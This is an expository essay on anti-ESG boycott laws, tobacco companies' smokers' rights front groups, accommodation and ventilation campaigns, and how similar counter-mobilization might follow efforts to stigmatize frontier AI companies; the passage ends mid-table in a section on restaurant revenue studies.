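# Anti-ESG laws, tobacco's counter-campaigns and the political response to stigmatizing AI companies

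## Campaigns of exclusion and the ways industries respond

Anti-ESG laws are US state laws that restrict or penalize the use of environmental, social and governance (ESG) considerations in investment and lending. They are one way an industry and its political allies fight back when campaigners try to persuade people that it is unfit to finance, work for or do business with. The documented cases come from tobacco and fossil fuels. Some critics of the companies that build advanced AI now want those companies stigmatized in a similar way.

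In October 2017, BNP Paribas, one of Europe's largest banks, announced that it would stop doing business with companies whose main activity was oil and gas from shale or oil from tar sands. It would also stop financing projects meant mainly to transport or export those fuels (BNP Paribas, 2017). Campaigners had pushed for these restrictions, and earlier that year a tribal chairman and an organizer from the Sierra Club, a US environmental group, had traveled to Paris to ask banks to refuse gas export projects in the Rio Grande Valley of Texas, according to the club's *BNP Paribas Makes Sweeping Announcement to Cut Business With Tar Sands, Pipelines and LNG* (2017).

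In 2021 the Texas legislature passed a law against financial firms that "boycott" energy companies. In August 2022 Comptroller Glenn Hegar, the state's chief financial officer, published a list of ten such firms, including BNP Paribas, and nearly 350 investment funds (Texas Comptroller, 2022). The law required state pension funds to sell their shares in the listed firms. A separate clause closed larger public contracts to any company that would not certify in writing that it did not boycott energy companies. Axios' *BlackRock, UBS and 348 ESG funds "banned" in Texas* (2022) described the listed firms more loosely as barred from doing business with the state. According to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2021), the sponsor's reason for the law was that a "fossil fuel discrimination movement is denying capital" to the state's energy businesses.

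### The terms

A delegitimization campaign is an organized effort to make an industry's ordinary business seem morally unacceptable. A protest against one oil spill is not a delegitimization campaign, because the protesters object to how the company runs its pipelines rather than to the oil business itself.

Exclusion is a refusal to finance, insure, invest in, contract with or host a company because of what it does. Divestment is a form of exclusion in which investors sell their holdings in an industry, usually on moral or risk grounds. Stigma is the discredit that a business and those who deal with it suffer once enough people see the business as shameful. Counter-mobilization is organized action by a targeted industry and its allies to defeat or punish the campaign against it.

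ESG is a looser idea than any of these, which caused much of the later legal trouble. A bank may turn down a coal mine because it thinks coal is wrong, or because it expects the mine to lose money as demand falls. Both decisions can be called ESG, and they look the same from outside. The Texas legislature tried to separate them by purpose, defining a boycott as an action "solely or primarily" intended to penalize a company, or to limit dealings with it, because of its fossil fuel business. Someone therefore has to judge a bank's main intention. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager and another of the ten listed firms, told The Texas Tribune (2022) that it did not boycott fossil fuels at all and had invested over $100 billion of its clients' money in Texas energy companies.

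### How campaigners expect exclusion to work

Campaigners who want a law must persuade a legislature, where a large industry usually has allies. Exclusion campaigns bypass the legislature by targeting the intermediaries a company depends on, such as banks, insurers, investors and landlords. Stop the Money Pipeline, a campaign that the Sierra Club (2020) helped launch, demanded that big banks, asset managers and insurers stop supporting fossil fuels.

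An intermediary is easier to pressure than the industry itself. An oil company cannot give up oil and remain an oil company, but a bank that lends to many industries can give up some of its oil lending. The bank also has customers, staff and recruits who may dislike the connection. Moral condemnation that an oil company can ignore may therefore move its bank. Once one bank has moved, campaigners can cite it as an example to the others. When BNP Paribas made its announcement, BankTrack's *BNP Paribas takes the global lead in excluding unconventional fossil fuels from portfolio* carried a statement from Lucie Pinson of Friends of the Earth France calling on all other commercial banks to follow.

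The withdrawal should then raise the target's costs, because fewer lenders or insurers are competing for its business. If a company borrows $1 billion and the loss of several banks adds a quarter of a percentage point to its interest rate, it pays $2.5 million more a year. That is a small sum for a large oil company, and it pays nothing extra if another lender offers the old rate. Divestment has even less effect on costs, because an investor who sells shares sells them to another investor and no money leaves the company. A lower share price hurts the company mainly when it wants to raise money by issuing new shares.

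Campaigners expect the stigma of exclusion to weaken an industry's political protection, as well as expecting exclusion to raise its borrowing costs. If it affected only those costs, exclusion would often achieve little. Politicians who took the industry's donations and defended its tax treatment may find the association embarrassing once respectable banks have publicly cut ties, and regulation that had no chance before may then become possible. By this reasoning, a bank's announcement is useful to campaigners even if a competitor makes the loan instead. The political effect is harder to test than the financial one because a shift in political mood has many causes, whereas interest rates can at least be measured.

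Announcements can also overstate the policies behind them. In February 2020 the Sierra Club told its supporters that JPMorgan Chase had committed not to fund new oil and gas drilling across the Arctic or new coal-fired power projects anywhere. PBS's *JPMorgan cuts back lending to coal companies and Arctic drillers* reported narrower terms. The Arctic ban applied to finance for particular projects, coal plants designed to capture their carbon remained eligible, and the bank still lent to coal companies, which it planned to phase out as borrowers by 2024. Campaigners have reason to present a partial withdrawal as a complete one, and so do the industry's defenders, who need evidence of a boycott.

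### When opponents organize

The standard account of when a movement provokes an organized opposition comes from the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg, in an article of 1996. As Simin Fadaee summarizes it in a chapter of Derichs and Fennert's *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (2014), a countermovement tends to arise under three conditions:

- the original movement shows signs of success;
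- its goals threaten the interests of some group;
- political allies are available to help the opposition organize.

Texas fits this pattern well. By 2021 campaigners could cite BNP Paribas, JPMorgan and a coal divestment by BlackRock as successes. They were threatening oil and gas, which the bill's sponsor said made up nearly a third of the state's economic output and provided more than a tenth of the funding for its budget. The industry had allies in the legislature and the comptroller, and the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, had made the bill a priority. "If you boycott Texas energy, Texas will boycott you," said Jason Isaac, the foundation's energy director.

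Isaac's line also illustrates an observation Fadaee reports from several scholars, that opposing movements grow alike in their language and methods. The state responded to a boycott with its own boycott, and both sides claimed to speak for the same pensioners. The sponsor said that managers who invest according to political trends threaten retirees' futures, while BlackRock said that officials who politicize pension funds damage retirees' returns.

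Meyer and Staggenborg add that opposition is more likely to become a lasting countermovement if its leaders can present the dispute as part of a wider division over values. A dispute over the terms of bank loans would interest few voters, but when Hegar announced the list, he spoke of "environmental crusaders in Washington, D.C., and Wall Street" and of financial firms pushing a hidden social and political agenda.

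Such an account is easy to confirm after the event, because anyone who knows that a countermovement arose can usually find a threatened interest and a willing ally. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions* (Furuta and Bromley, 2025) comes closer to testing it, using data on 162 to 164 countries from 1990 to 2018. Organizations working against action on climate change were most likely to be present in countries with more extensive environmental policies and institutions, after controlling for wealth, democracy and the general density of associations. Oil revenue, emissions per person and the size of the industrial sector did not predict their presence. These findings support the idea that success provokes opposition and count against the view that economic interests alone explain it.

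Money may still matter, though. The study records only whether a country has any such organization, so it counts one small think tank the same as the whole American network and provides little evidence about strength. Furuta and Bromley accept that, within the United States, more than a decade of research ties the movement to corporate financial interests as well as to anti-government conservatism. Plausibly, visible success decides whether an opposition forms, while the wealth of the threatened interest has more to do with how long the opposition lasts. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, which compares 26 American gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups, is consistent with this reading. It finds that both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns, but it attributes the longer growth to the side with steadier revenue. An industry defending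 its own sales has steadier revenue than almost any campaign.

A victory can also strengthen the losing side. Staggenborg, in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* (2024), describes how the Supreme Court's legalization of abortion in 1973 gave opponents of abortion the impetus to mobilize, and how the reversal of that ruling in 2022 gave it to supporters of abortion rights. After a mixed decision in 1992, both sides quickly claimed to have lost, because a threat attracts supporters. If the pattern carries over to finance, an industry that defeats a campaign of exclusion may revive it.

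Under Fadaee's stricter definition, a countermovement must itself be a social movement, which is looser and more voluntary than an interest group, so an industry's lobbying would not count. "Counter-mobilization" is a safer term for what tobacco and oil companies did because it covers lobbyists and friendly officials as well as any genuine popular support.

In *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (2015), the political scientist Alan Bloomfield uses "norm antipreneurs" to mean actors who defend an established standard of behavior against reformers, either by denying that it does any harm or by criticizing the proposed replacement. They usually have the advantage because people tend to favor the status quo and institutions often give defenders chances to block a change, or at least to stop precedents from accumulating.

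### The instruments

An industry under this kind of pressure can choose where to push back. The table sorts the main instruments by what they act on.

| Acts on | Main instruments | How they help the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Groups of customers, such as smokers' rights groups; laws that protect users. Some groups are front groups: they present themselves as independent, but an industry created or funds them. | A restriction on the product looks like an attack on ordinary people. |
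| Rules | Accommodation, the tobacco companies' program of separate areas and ventilation in place of smoking bans; preemption, in which a higher government's law overrides or forbids rules made by a lower one; right-to-compute laws, which require government to justify strictly any limit on owning or using computing resources. | A milder rule takes the place of a strict one, or makes the strict one harder to adopt. |
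| Intermediaries | Energy-boycott laws, which bar state business with financial firms that officials judge to shun fossil fuels; restricted lists, on which a state official publishes the names of such firms; arguments against divestment by public funds. | Leaving the industry costs a bank or investor more than staying. |
| Critics | Subpoenas; SLAPPs, lawsuits meant to silence or exhaust a critic through cost rather than to win on the merits. | Criticism becomes expensive, even for critics who are right. |
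| Physical protest | Critical infrastructure laws, which raise the penalties for trespass or damage at listed sites such as pipelines. | Fewer people risk a blockade. |
| Elections | Super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. | Friendly candidates gain money, and hostile ones have something to fear. |

Model bills, which are draft laws written for legislators in many states to copy, do not fit in a single row because they can quickly spread several kinds of instruments. The rows also differ in how directly they address exclusion. Only measures aimed at intermediaries directly target a bank's or insurer's decision to stop serving an industry. A smokers' group or a super PAC tries to preserve the political protection that exclusion would erode.

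To judge any of these instruments, it helps to know who starts it, what triggers it, who bears the cost and what stops it. The answers are often less obvious than the instrument's name suggests. For example, the criteria for the Texas list included public pledges to exceed federal and state environmental requirements, according to Axios' *Texas threatens divestments from alleged energy-boycotting banks* (2022). Yet JPMorgan was not among the ten firms listed, despite its well-publicized limits on coal and Arctic lending, so an official evidently had some discretion over which firms to penalize.

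These campaigns can also cost people outside the dispute money. Texas legislators anticipated this and allowed a pension fund to stop selling if it could prove that the sales would lose it money. A measure may end because a court blocks it, legislators repeal it or its target gives in. Texas took BlackRock off its list in June 2025, nearly three years after adding it. The Texas Comptroller (2025) explained that the company had sharply cut the number of its funds that prohibited oil and gas investment and had moved away from blanket policies. The state saw this as proof that the measure had worked, but it is weaker evidence of whether Texas energy companies had been short of capital in the first place.

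### Why AI companies come into it

A frontier AI company is one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Some critics hold that building such systems is too dangerous to count as a legitimate business. Because this criticism targets the companies' ordinary business, it has the form of a delegitimization campaign. These companies also depend on many outsiders, including investors, chip suppliers, electric utilities and the owners of data centers, the buildings that house their computers. Any of these could in principle refuse to deal with them. Google has large profits from other products and data centers of its own, while a younger company that rents its computing and raises money from investors is far more exposed to such refusals. If Meyer and Staggenborg are right, the fiercest response to exclusion should come after the first visible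 refusal by an important investor or supplier, and from the governments with the most to lose.

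## Smokers' rights groups and laws protecting smokers

Around 1980, tobacco executives saw the erosion of "the social acceptability of smoking" as a "serious long term threat" to their business, according to TobaccoTactics' *History of Forest*, a page on a University of Bath website that tracks the industry's methods. One response was to have smokers defend smoking. A legislator who did not want to be seen helping a cigarette company might still listen to voters who felt harassed over a legal habit.

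Most of the resulting groups were front groups. Gannon, Bach and colleagues explain in *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (2023) that such groups give officials and the public the impression that independent people share the company's position. A smokers' group also gives the company a network it can mobilize quickly against a proposed smoking restriction.

In a 2007 article, *"We will speak as the smoker"*, Elizabeth Smith and Ruth Malone used internal industry documents to study smokers' rights groups. TobaccoTactics' page *Forest*, which draws partly on their work, reports that the industry has created or planned such groups in at least 26 countries since 1979. The companies wanted the groups to keep up a "controversy" over second-hand smoke, counter public health lobbyists and shift the argument from the industry to smokers. Because the count includes groups that were only planned, it reflects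 the companies' ambitions better than their achievements.

Some of the groups existed in little more than name. The Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *Tobacco industry front groups in Canada* reports that R.J. Reynolds, one of the largest US cigarette companies, had a lawyer and a scientist instruct the public relations firm that was arranging a press conference. The firm was to present the event as the release of a study commissioned by disgruntled Canadian smokers. In Europe, Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, cultivated a network of smokers' groups in the late 1980s and early 1990s to help block restrictions on smoking in public places.

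### How companies organized their customers

Tobacco companies sold through shops and did not automatically know who their customers were, so they first had to collect names. R.J. Reynolds sent out field coordinators for what it called the "Partisan Movement". They recruited smokers, tobacco industry employees, and people in businesses that depended on tobacco, such as retailers, growers and advertisers, according to *Smokers Rights Groups*, an entry in SourceWatch, a wiki about public relations and lobbying. Other organizers bought full-page newspaper advertisements with free telephone numbers and added every smoker who called to a mailing list.

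The companies then had to keep these people interested. Philip Morris published *Smokers Advocate*, while R.J. Reynolds published *Choice* and ran a telephone "Action Line". The companies could use these to tell smokers about a proposed tax or ban and present it as an attack on them.

When a decision was near, organizers asked smokers for one specific action. In 1994 the National Smokers Alliance, the most ambitious of the American groups, wrote to hundreds of thousands of smokers, urging them to send the federal workplace safety agency letters opposing a rule it was considering. Members could also call a free number to learn which officials to pressure that week. In 2013 the website of Forest, a British group, let visitors send a template letter to a member of Parliament with one click.

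Smokers' groups could also put pressure on businesses. The Alliance gave its recruits stickers to leave in shops and restaurants, with a blank for writing in how much they had just spent there. In a list of ideas for Philip Morris, Burson-Marsteller, the public relations firm that ran the Alliance, suggested an advertising campaign to draw customers away from Taco Bell, a restaurant chain that had voluntarily gone smoke-free, according to SourceWatch's *Additional Items for Discussion*. The suggestion resembles the later energy-boycott laws in its reasoning that a business should lose money for siding with the campaigners.

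### The National Smokers Alliance

Burson-Marsteller set up a grassroots lobbying unit in 1992, and the unit created the Alliance on behalf of Philip Morris the following year, according to TobaccoTactics. The Alliance's president was Thomas Humber, a Burson-Marsteller vice president. He had worked for about ten years at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson before joining Philip Morris in Europe, according to SourceWatch's *W Thomas Humber*. The Alliance's advisers included prominent Republicans and Democrats, among them a former White House press secretary.

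SourceWatch's *National Smokers Alliance* reprints the fullest contemporary account of the group, a hostile one by John Stauber, a critic of the public relations industry. By mid-1994, the Alliance was paying hundreds of young people, mostly unemployed college students, to sign up smokers in bars and bowling alleys in cities including Washington, Atlanta and New York. Its organizers left the names of corporate funders off its materials. In a draft text from the same year, a tobacco company called it an alliance "of, by and for" America's 50 million smokers and said that the company had worked with four other firms to "facilitate" the Alliance's development.

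The Alliance claimed 300,000 members in 1994 and more than 3 million by 2001. According to its own figures, 180 paid recruiters in Chicago, who collected names from people having a drink, enrolled over 40,000 members in two months, or about four a day each. Signing up this way is little evidence that someone would later write a letter or come to a hearing. Callers to the free number also received three months of the newsletter at no charge.

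The Alliance's finances cast further doubt on the figure of 3 million members. New members were supposed to pay $10, so 3 million people paying that every year would have brought in $30 million a year. Yet when Philip Morris withdrew its support, Humber had to write to Lorillard, another cigarette company, in July 1999 to ask for money. In January 2001 the board voted to dissolve the organization. The National Smokers Alliance (2001) said it was "neither out of money nor" defeated, but that continuing would require a "massive diversion" of effort into fundraising. A group with even a few hundred thousand committed, paying members should not have had that problem. Some of the remaining assets went to the Center for Individual Freedom, a project Humber had mentioned in the letter to Lorillard.

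In the closing statement, Humber claimed more than a fair share of political and legal victories. *Consent and counter-mobilization* (2007), a history of the Alliance in the *Journal of Health Communication*, however, finds that the group's efforts to weaken tobacco regulations and taxes worked only in some campaigns, despite combining ordinary lobbying with professional techniques for shaping opinion. The Alliance also promoted accommodation, the industry's alternative to smoking bans, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the companies' other work.

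### Forest in Britain

Forest, short for the Freedom Organisation for the Right to Enjoy Smoking Tobacco, dates from 1979 and is still active. It traces its origin to Sir Christopher Foxley-Norris, a retired air chief marshal who reputedly founded it after someone at Reading station told him to put out his pipe. According to internal documents, Foxley-Norris wrote to British American Tobacco in 1978 seeking a paid job running a smokers' consumer association, and the company's staff replied that they had been thinking along similar lines.

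Tobacco companies paid Forest's start-up costs in the hope that members would later fund it. An advertising drive for members failed, costing £70 per recruit, and the group became practically inactive. The companies feared that if it closed, opponents of smoking would cite the closure as proof of changing public attitudes. They offered new money on condition that Forest reorganize and replace its chief executive. In 1981 their trade council planned for a public relations agency, Good Relations, to guide the group almost daily. The agency was to write the new director's job description, and it later prepared briefings on Forest's position on critical issues.

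According to the minutes of an industry committee, Forest would need considerable independence, but this would "ultimately be controlled by the industry's funding". That independence was useful to the industry because Forest could attack the science on second-hand smoke without the product liability worries that restrained manufacturers. A 1983 document expressed the hope that Forest would become "an aggressive and intemperate adversary" of the anti-smoking movement.

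TobaccoTactics notes that tobacco companies probably didn't need to give Forest day-to-day instructions, since it chose directors from the libertarian right who already opposed regulation. Forest points out that the companies do not appoint its staff. It has also cited, as evidence of its independence, a campaign against the customs service that cost it one company's funding in 2001. The episode supports both views, because Forest acted against a funder's wishes and was punished for it.

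Unlike the Alliance, Forest is fairly open about its funding. In January 2000 its director, Simon Clark, told a parliamentary committee that the industry supplied 96 percent of its £250,000 budget. Its income later rose with the debate over plain packaging for cigarettes, from £175,000 in 2010, when the government said it would consider the policy, to £346,000 in 2012, when the public consultation took place. Forest announced that 235,000 people had signed against plain packaging, though critics questioned whether the signatures were genuine.

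According to TobaccoTactics, Forest's first stated aim in 2026 was to counteract the "denormalisation" of smoking and smokers. That year Parliament enacted a ban on tobacco sales to a younger generation, a measure Forest had opposed since 2023.

### Why smokers were hard to enlist

Patel and Schmidt (2017), in *Should Employers Be Permitted not to Hire Smokers?*, report that about 69 percent of American smokers want to quit and that only 3 to 5 percent of unaided first attempts succeed. A smoker who wants to quit may resent a smoking ban and still welcome its help. Stauber wrote in 1994 that half of smokers favored stricter government regulation of smoking. *Introducing oral tobacco for tobacco harm reduction* observes that smokers have never had an organized lobby apart from the pro-tobacco one. It suggests that one cause is ambivalence, since smokers usually know they are dependent but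 often like to see themselves as free.

Funding was the other difficulty, because the groups could not operate without company money but looked like company agents if they took it. A spokeswoman for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, saw this in 1990. If the institute paid smokers' groups to come to Washington, she asked, "wouldn't they then be viewed as an arm of the tobacco industry?" By May 1994, about a year after the Alliance's launch, a *National Journal* reporter was writing that it looked increasingly like a subsidiary of Burson-Marsteller.

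Exposure of their industry ties made these groups less credible as representatives of ordinary smokers, but it did not always end them. The industry knew in the early 1980s that the public already regarded Forest as its tool, and Forest has survived for more than four decades since. The Alliance collapsed after its main funder left. Tobacco companies evidently still consider such groups worth funding. The big four international companies have all funded the organization that set up the World Vapers Alliance, a newer consumer group, according to TobaccoTactics' *Lobby Groups*.

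### State laws against rejecting smokers

In the 1980s, some employers stopped hiring smokers. By 1985, 15 percent of US companies allowed or required a preference for nonsmoking applicants, according to *Tobacco industry attempts to frame smoking as a 'disability'* (van der Eijk and Glantz, 2017). Outright refusal was rarer. The *Legislative Briefing Kit* of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) cited a 1988 survey that found 6 percent of employers discriminating over off-duty habits. For the tobacco companies, these rejections were a strong sign that smoking had become disreputable, and they gave customers a reason to quit.

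Legislatures responded quickly. As of January 2015, 29 states and the District of Columbia had laws giving smokers some protection in employment, 28 of them passed between the late 1980s and early 1990s. Kentucky's law bars employers from disadvantaging someone for being "a smoker or nonsmoker", in the same sentence that covers race, religion, sex and disability. North Dakota's law protects any lawful activity away from work and outside working hours. New Jersey's lets an employer reject a smoker only for a rational reason related to the job.

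The protection is narrower than the laws' wording suggests. Patel and Schmidt found that only seven states covered all employees without exception, and that 15 of the laws extended to the private sector. Eleven jurisdictions let employers insist on nonsmokers where the job truly requires it. Some laws exclude police officers or firefighters, and nine states let certain nonprofits, such as cancer charities, refuse to employ smokers because smoking conflicts with their purpose.

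The ACLU lobbied for many of these laws, sometimes with the tobacco industry. In New Hampshire, a Philip Morris lobbyist who had once been speaker of the state House brought the bill to its sponsor. In an August 1990 letter, Lewis Maltby, who worked on employment rights at the ACLU, told a colleague that Philip Morris had given the national office $75,000 a year for three years from 1988 to support its work on liberties in the workplace. He added that the two had cooperated closely on particular bills. In the same letter, which the archive catalogs as Maltby (1990), *Employment Discrimination Against Smokers*, he compared the treatment of smokers with discrimination against racial minorities and women.

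Van der Eijk and Glantz put Philip Morris's total payments to the ACLU at over $1 million between 1987 and 1993, and note that both sides kept the funding quiet. The critical report *Allies* says that the ACLU's director solicited the grants himself. But it also puts Philip Morris's share of the group's 1990 revenue at less than half a percent, so the company probably didn't buy the ACLU's opinion. More plausibly, the money let the ACLU do much more about something it already believed. A former legal director defended accepting such money: "It's self-destructive to turn away money for constructive projects."

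Partnering with the ACLU gave the tobacco industry a respectable spokesman. *Smoking or My Job?*, a study of US news coverage of nonsmoker-only hiring, found that about 22 percent of items mentioned the ACLU or other libertarian organizations, and about 17 percent quoted them. Only 8 percent mentioned the tobacco industry and 2 percent quoted it, although the industry had initiated and funded the ACLU's campaign for laws protecting smokers.

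### The disability-law campaign

The Tobacco Institute also sought national protection for smokers through the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the 1990 civil rights law for disabled people. This was awkward for an industry that called smoking a free choice and denied that nicotine was addictive, because arguing that addiction made smokers disabled would have conceded the most damaging point against the companies.

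The institute's lawyers found a way for the companies to claim the law's protection without admitting addiction. The law's definition of disability covered people with an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, people with a record of such an impairment, and people whom others regard as having one. The last category could protect, for example, someone with HIV but no symptoms whom an employer wrongly treated as incapable. On the institute's theory, an employer who rejected smokers as addicts was treating them as impaired, whether or not they were.

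The tobacco industry first had to keep Congress from ruling out nicotine addiction as a disability. In September 1989 the Senate excluded all disorders involving current use of psychoactive substances, which would have included nicotine. The institute worked with allied civil rights groups to narrow the exclusion in the House version to illegal drugs. Bob Whittaker, a Kansas congressman, then proposed stating in the committee's report that nicotine addiction alone was not a disability. The institute planned for Thomas Bliley, a Virginia congressman who supported the industry, to negotiate milder wording. Van der Eijk and Glantz found no record that Whittaker ever offered an amendment, and the final text closely followed Bliley's wording. The act excluded only disorders from illegal drug use and left it unclear whether smokers were covered.

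That ambiguity was more useful to the industry than a court ruling would have been. In December 1990 its lawyers advised that judges would probably reject the argument but that it could still "persuade corporate decision makers". The institute therefore paid John Fox, an employment lawyer, to teach employers about the new act. Fox gave at least 32 seminars between 1990 and 1992, usually under general titles such as "Countdown to Compliance". He compared smoking with conditions such as obesity and told the institute that he could often wait for someone in the audience to ask about smokers. The surviving seminar documents contain no mention of who was paying him. In its 1992 plan, the institute budgeted $200,000 for his seminars, writing and media tours.

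Fox also wrote for fire departments. Some state laws still allowed them to reject smokers, so the federal argument could apply to employers that the state campaign had missed. In 1992 he reported that a client with more than 70,000 employees had quietly dropped its restriction on hiring smokers. He made this report to the organization that paid him, and nobody has measured how many other employers changed their policies. The legal argument itself failed, as the lawyers had predicted. One court held that common sense ruled out treating smoking as a disability.

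### Refusal as discrimination

Employers who reject smokers normally give a business reason. Patel and Schmidt cite estimates that a smoker costs an average of $2,100 a year in extra health care and another $3,000 in absences, breaks and lower productivity. The state laws and the disability campaign both shifted the argument from those costs to the rights of the person refused. Once a statute lists smoking alongside race and religion, an employer has to justify refusing a smoker. As part of its plan for the disabilities act, the Tobacco Institute wanted to move the substance-use clause from the law's definitions to its list of defenses, so that employers would carry the burden of proof. Congress did not adopt that change.

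The sponsor of the Texas energy-boycott law also complained of discrimination, but against companies. The smoker laws protect individuals who may need a job, and do not require anyone to lend to a cigarette company or buy its shares. They helped the industry indirectly by making it harder for respectable employers to treat smoking as shameful.

The laws also have a serious defense that does not depend on the industry. Maltby argued that people have endless private habits that harm their health, and that an employer who may forbid cigarettes at home today may forbid beer tomorrow. Even the industry's opponents disagreed about nonsmoker-only hiring. In the study of news coverage, 96 items quoted tobacco control advocates or experts, and in 29 of them the people quoted opposed the practice. Some of Forest's supporters, such as the painter David Hockney and the musician Joe Jackson, had careers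 of their own and no obvious need for tobacco money, so they probably meant what they said.

Patel and Schmidt are unconvinced by the comparison with race, because nobody is born a smoker, and they criticize the industry's part in the laws. Yet they want every state to adopt one, with exceptions for jobs such as firefighting. They argue that bans on hiring smokers fall hardest on people who already have the least chance of getting a job, whatever Philip Morris hoped to gain by opposing the bans. About 45 percent of unemployed Americans smoked, compared with 28 percent of those in full-time work, and most smokers became addicted as teenagers.

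## The accommodation campaign and state laws that overrode local smoking bans

Smokers were hard to organize, partly because so many of them wanted to quit. Restaurant and bar owners made better allies for the tobacco companies. City councils knew the owners, who would fight a smoking ban if they thought it would drive customers away. In 1989 Philip Morris began its accommodation program to win the owners' support, promoting separate smoking areas and ventilation as the alternative to a ban. When cities passed bans anyway, the industry turned to preemption, asking state legislatures to override the local laws.

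Smoking bans threatened sales as well as reputation, because people who cannot smoke at work or in restaurants smoke less. In 1993 a Philip Morris analyst estimated that manufacturers would lose more than $1 billion a year in profit if smokers had three to five fewer cigarettes a day.

### From refusal to compromise

In 1978 the industry defeated a California ballot measure that would only have created smoking and nonsmoking sections. About a decade later, the Tobacco Institute considered a plan called "Operation Downunder", under which the companies would accept weak restrictions instead of opposing all of them. The institute decided against it, fearing that the offer would draw attention to smoking in public places and make other restrictions harder to resist. Philip Morris disagreed and went ahead on its own.

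Philip Morris first tried the program in Pittsburgh in June 1989, just after the city had restricted smoking. Restaurants put up a round sign, half red and half green like a yin-yang symbol, with the words "Smokers and Non-Smokers Welcome". The company spent $2 million to $4 million and recruited about 100 restaurants, which works out to at least $20,000 per restaurant. That spending makes sense only if the real audience was the public, which saw the message on 50 billboards and in almost every local publication. Guy Smith, a company vice president, was delighted that anti-smoking campaigners found the program "so difficult to criticize".

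Schneider, Sebrié and Fernández (2011), in *The so-called "Spanish model"*, used internal company documents to describe the version that Philip Morris took abroad. It came in three formats:

- Courtesy of Choice set up separate smoking and nonsmoking rooms, with ventilation to keep the smoke apart.
- Traditional Hospitality was for small cafes and bars, which would improve their air without separating anyone.
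- A Smoking Place provided lounges in large public spaces such as airports.

Philip Morris wrote that its objective was to encourage self-regulation and "preserve the social acceptability of smoking". The international program grew from 460 sites in 9 countries in 1995, at a cost of about $1 million, to 8,357 sites in 47 countries in 1999, at $15 million. The company chose some sites, including restaurants in the Belgian and Dutch parliaments and in the European Parliament in Strasbourg, because legislators ate there and could see the compromise working.

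The program also helped sell cigarettes. *Smoke Rings* (Lee, Fooks and colleagues, 2015) reports that Philip Morris named Atlanta a "Model City of Accommodation" for the 1996 Olympics, and that almost 1,000 businesses there displayed its signs. A quarter of the city's restaurants enlarged their smoking areas. At the airport, the company paid for eight glass-walled lounges with Marlboro signs, and its documents recorded a rise in cigarette sales from 20 packs a day to 100.

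### Paying the hospitality trade

In an internal document, Philip Morris called the hospitality industry "our greatest potential ally" but "not necessarily a natural partner", because most of these businesses did not sell its products. The company therefore used the fear of losing customers to give them their own reason to oppose smoking bans.

It also gave money to their trade associations, which could carry the message to thousands of owners. The tobacco industry funded and worked with more than 65 hospitality groups in the United States. In 1994 Philip Morris paid $200,000 to HORECA, an international association of hotels, restaurants and cafes, partly for its magazine and its management courses. In 1993 it had agreed to help pay for a position paper by HOTREC, which lobbied the European Community for 12 national hotel and restaurant associations. HOTREC's members were uneasy about a public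 link with a tobacco company. They asked for the support to come in the name of Kraft Jacobs Suchard, Philip Morris's food business, or to be as discreet as possible.

The tobacco industry could create an association if no existing one would cooperate. In 1987 Beverly Hills became the first city in California to ban smoking in all restaurants. A public relations firm working for the industry set up the Beverly Hills Restaurant Association, which announced that business had fallen by 30 percent. The city council then relaxed the ban to allow smoking sections. Sales tax records later showed that the ban had not affected restaurant revenue.

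Genuine trade associations did not always side with the tobacco industry. The California Restaurant Association supported a statewide smoking ban, largely because its members feared lawsuits from workers who had breathed customers' smoke. Tobacco interests responded by creating rival restaurant and tavern groups in the state.

### The ventilation argument

Ventilation let the industry present second-hand smoke as an engineering problem. In 1990 Philip Morris gave $1 million to a professor at Virginia Polytechnic Institute to test a system that fed filtered air into a room from the floor. An industry assessment concluded from the nicotine left in the air that smoking indoors "may not be possible" with the system. The company nevertheless announced in press releases in 1991 that the system cut airborne material from tobacco smoke to a tenth of the level in a conventionally ventilated room.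 Both statements could be true, because a tenth of a high level can still be too high, but the press releases did not mention nicotine.

Philip Morris stated on the website for its later ventilation program that the program "does not purport to address health effects" of tobacco smoke. The industry instead pressed the engineers who write building standards to judge air by its smell. Industry research had found that people who cannot see or smell smoke assume they are not breathing any.

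The best-known study favorable to ventilation came from the Black Dog, a pub in Toronto. Its system drew air from the nonsmoking area into the smoking area and then expelled it outdoors. Roger Jenkins, a chemist whom the tobacco industry had long funded, reported that smoke levels in the nonsmoking area were not significantly different from those in smoke-free venues. His published paper omitted the particle readings from the smoking area and did not report how much smoke the pub's workers were exposed to. Another researcher, James Repace, measured the air in the smoking area and found nine times as many fine particles as outdoors and 19 times the outdoor level of one group of carcinogens. His readings suggest that the staff who served the smokers were still breathing heavily polluted air. The system cost about $20,000 over a five-year lease, plus the energy to heat or cool air that the pub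 could not recirculate.

Few businesses separated smokers as thoroughly as the Black Dog. In 1986 the US surgeon general concluded that separating smokers from nonsmokers within the same air space might reduce exposure but would not eliminate it. Separate rooms did not fully solve the problem either. *Hotel smoking policies and their implementation* (Zakarian, Quintana and colleagues, 2017) reports that nonsmoking rooms contained more nicotine in hotels that also had smoking rooms than in hotels that had none. The paper's own survey of 383 California hotels suggests why. More than 90 percent of the multistory hotels with smoking rooms scattered them among the nonsmoking ones, and about half the hotels with smoking rooms sometimes gave them to guests who had asked for nonsmoking rooms.

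Ventilation was politically useful to the tobacco companies whether or not it worked, because an owner who had paid for an expensive system had a new reason to oppose a smoking ban that would make it pointless.

### What bans did to restaurant and bar revenue

Claims like the one in Beverly Hills became routine. *Impact of smoke-free policies on businesses, the hospitality sector*, a chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency (IARC), describes how the tobacco industry argued against bans with claims of lost revenue, lost jobs and business closures. City councils then had to choose between conflicting studies.

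A review published in 2003 went through 97 English-language studies that had appeared by August 2002. The reviewers looked for four features of a sound study:

- objective data, such as tax receipts or employment figures;
- all the data from after the law took effect and from several years before it;
- statistical methods that allow for long-term trends and random variation;
- an adjustment for the general state of the economy.

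Each feature guards against a particular mistake. An owner who resents a ban may sincerely but wrongly report that business is worse, so the reviewers classed such reports as subjective. A difference between one month before the law and one month after it may reflect only a change in the weather, and a fall in sales caused by a recession can be mistaken for an effect of the ban.

| | Supported by the tobacco industry | Funded by others |
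|---|---|---|
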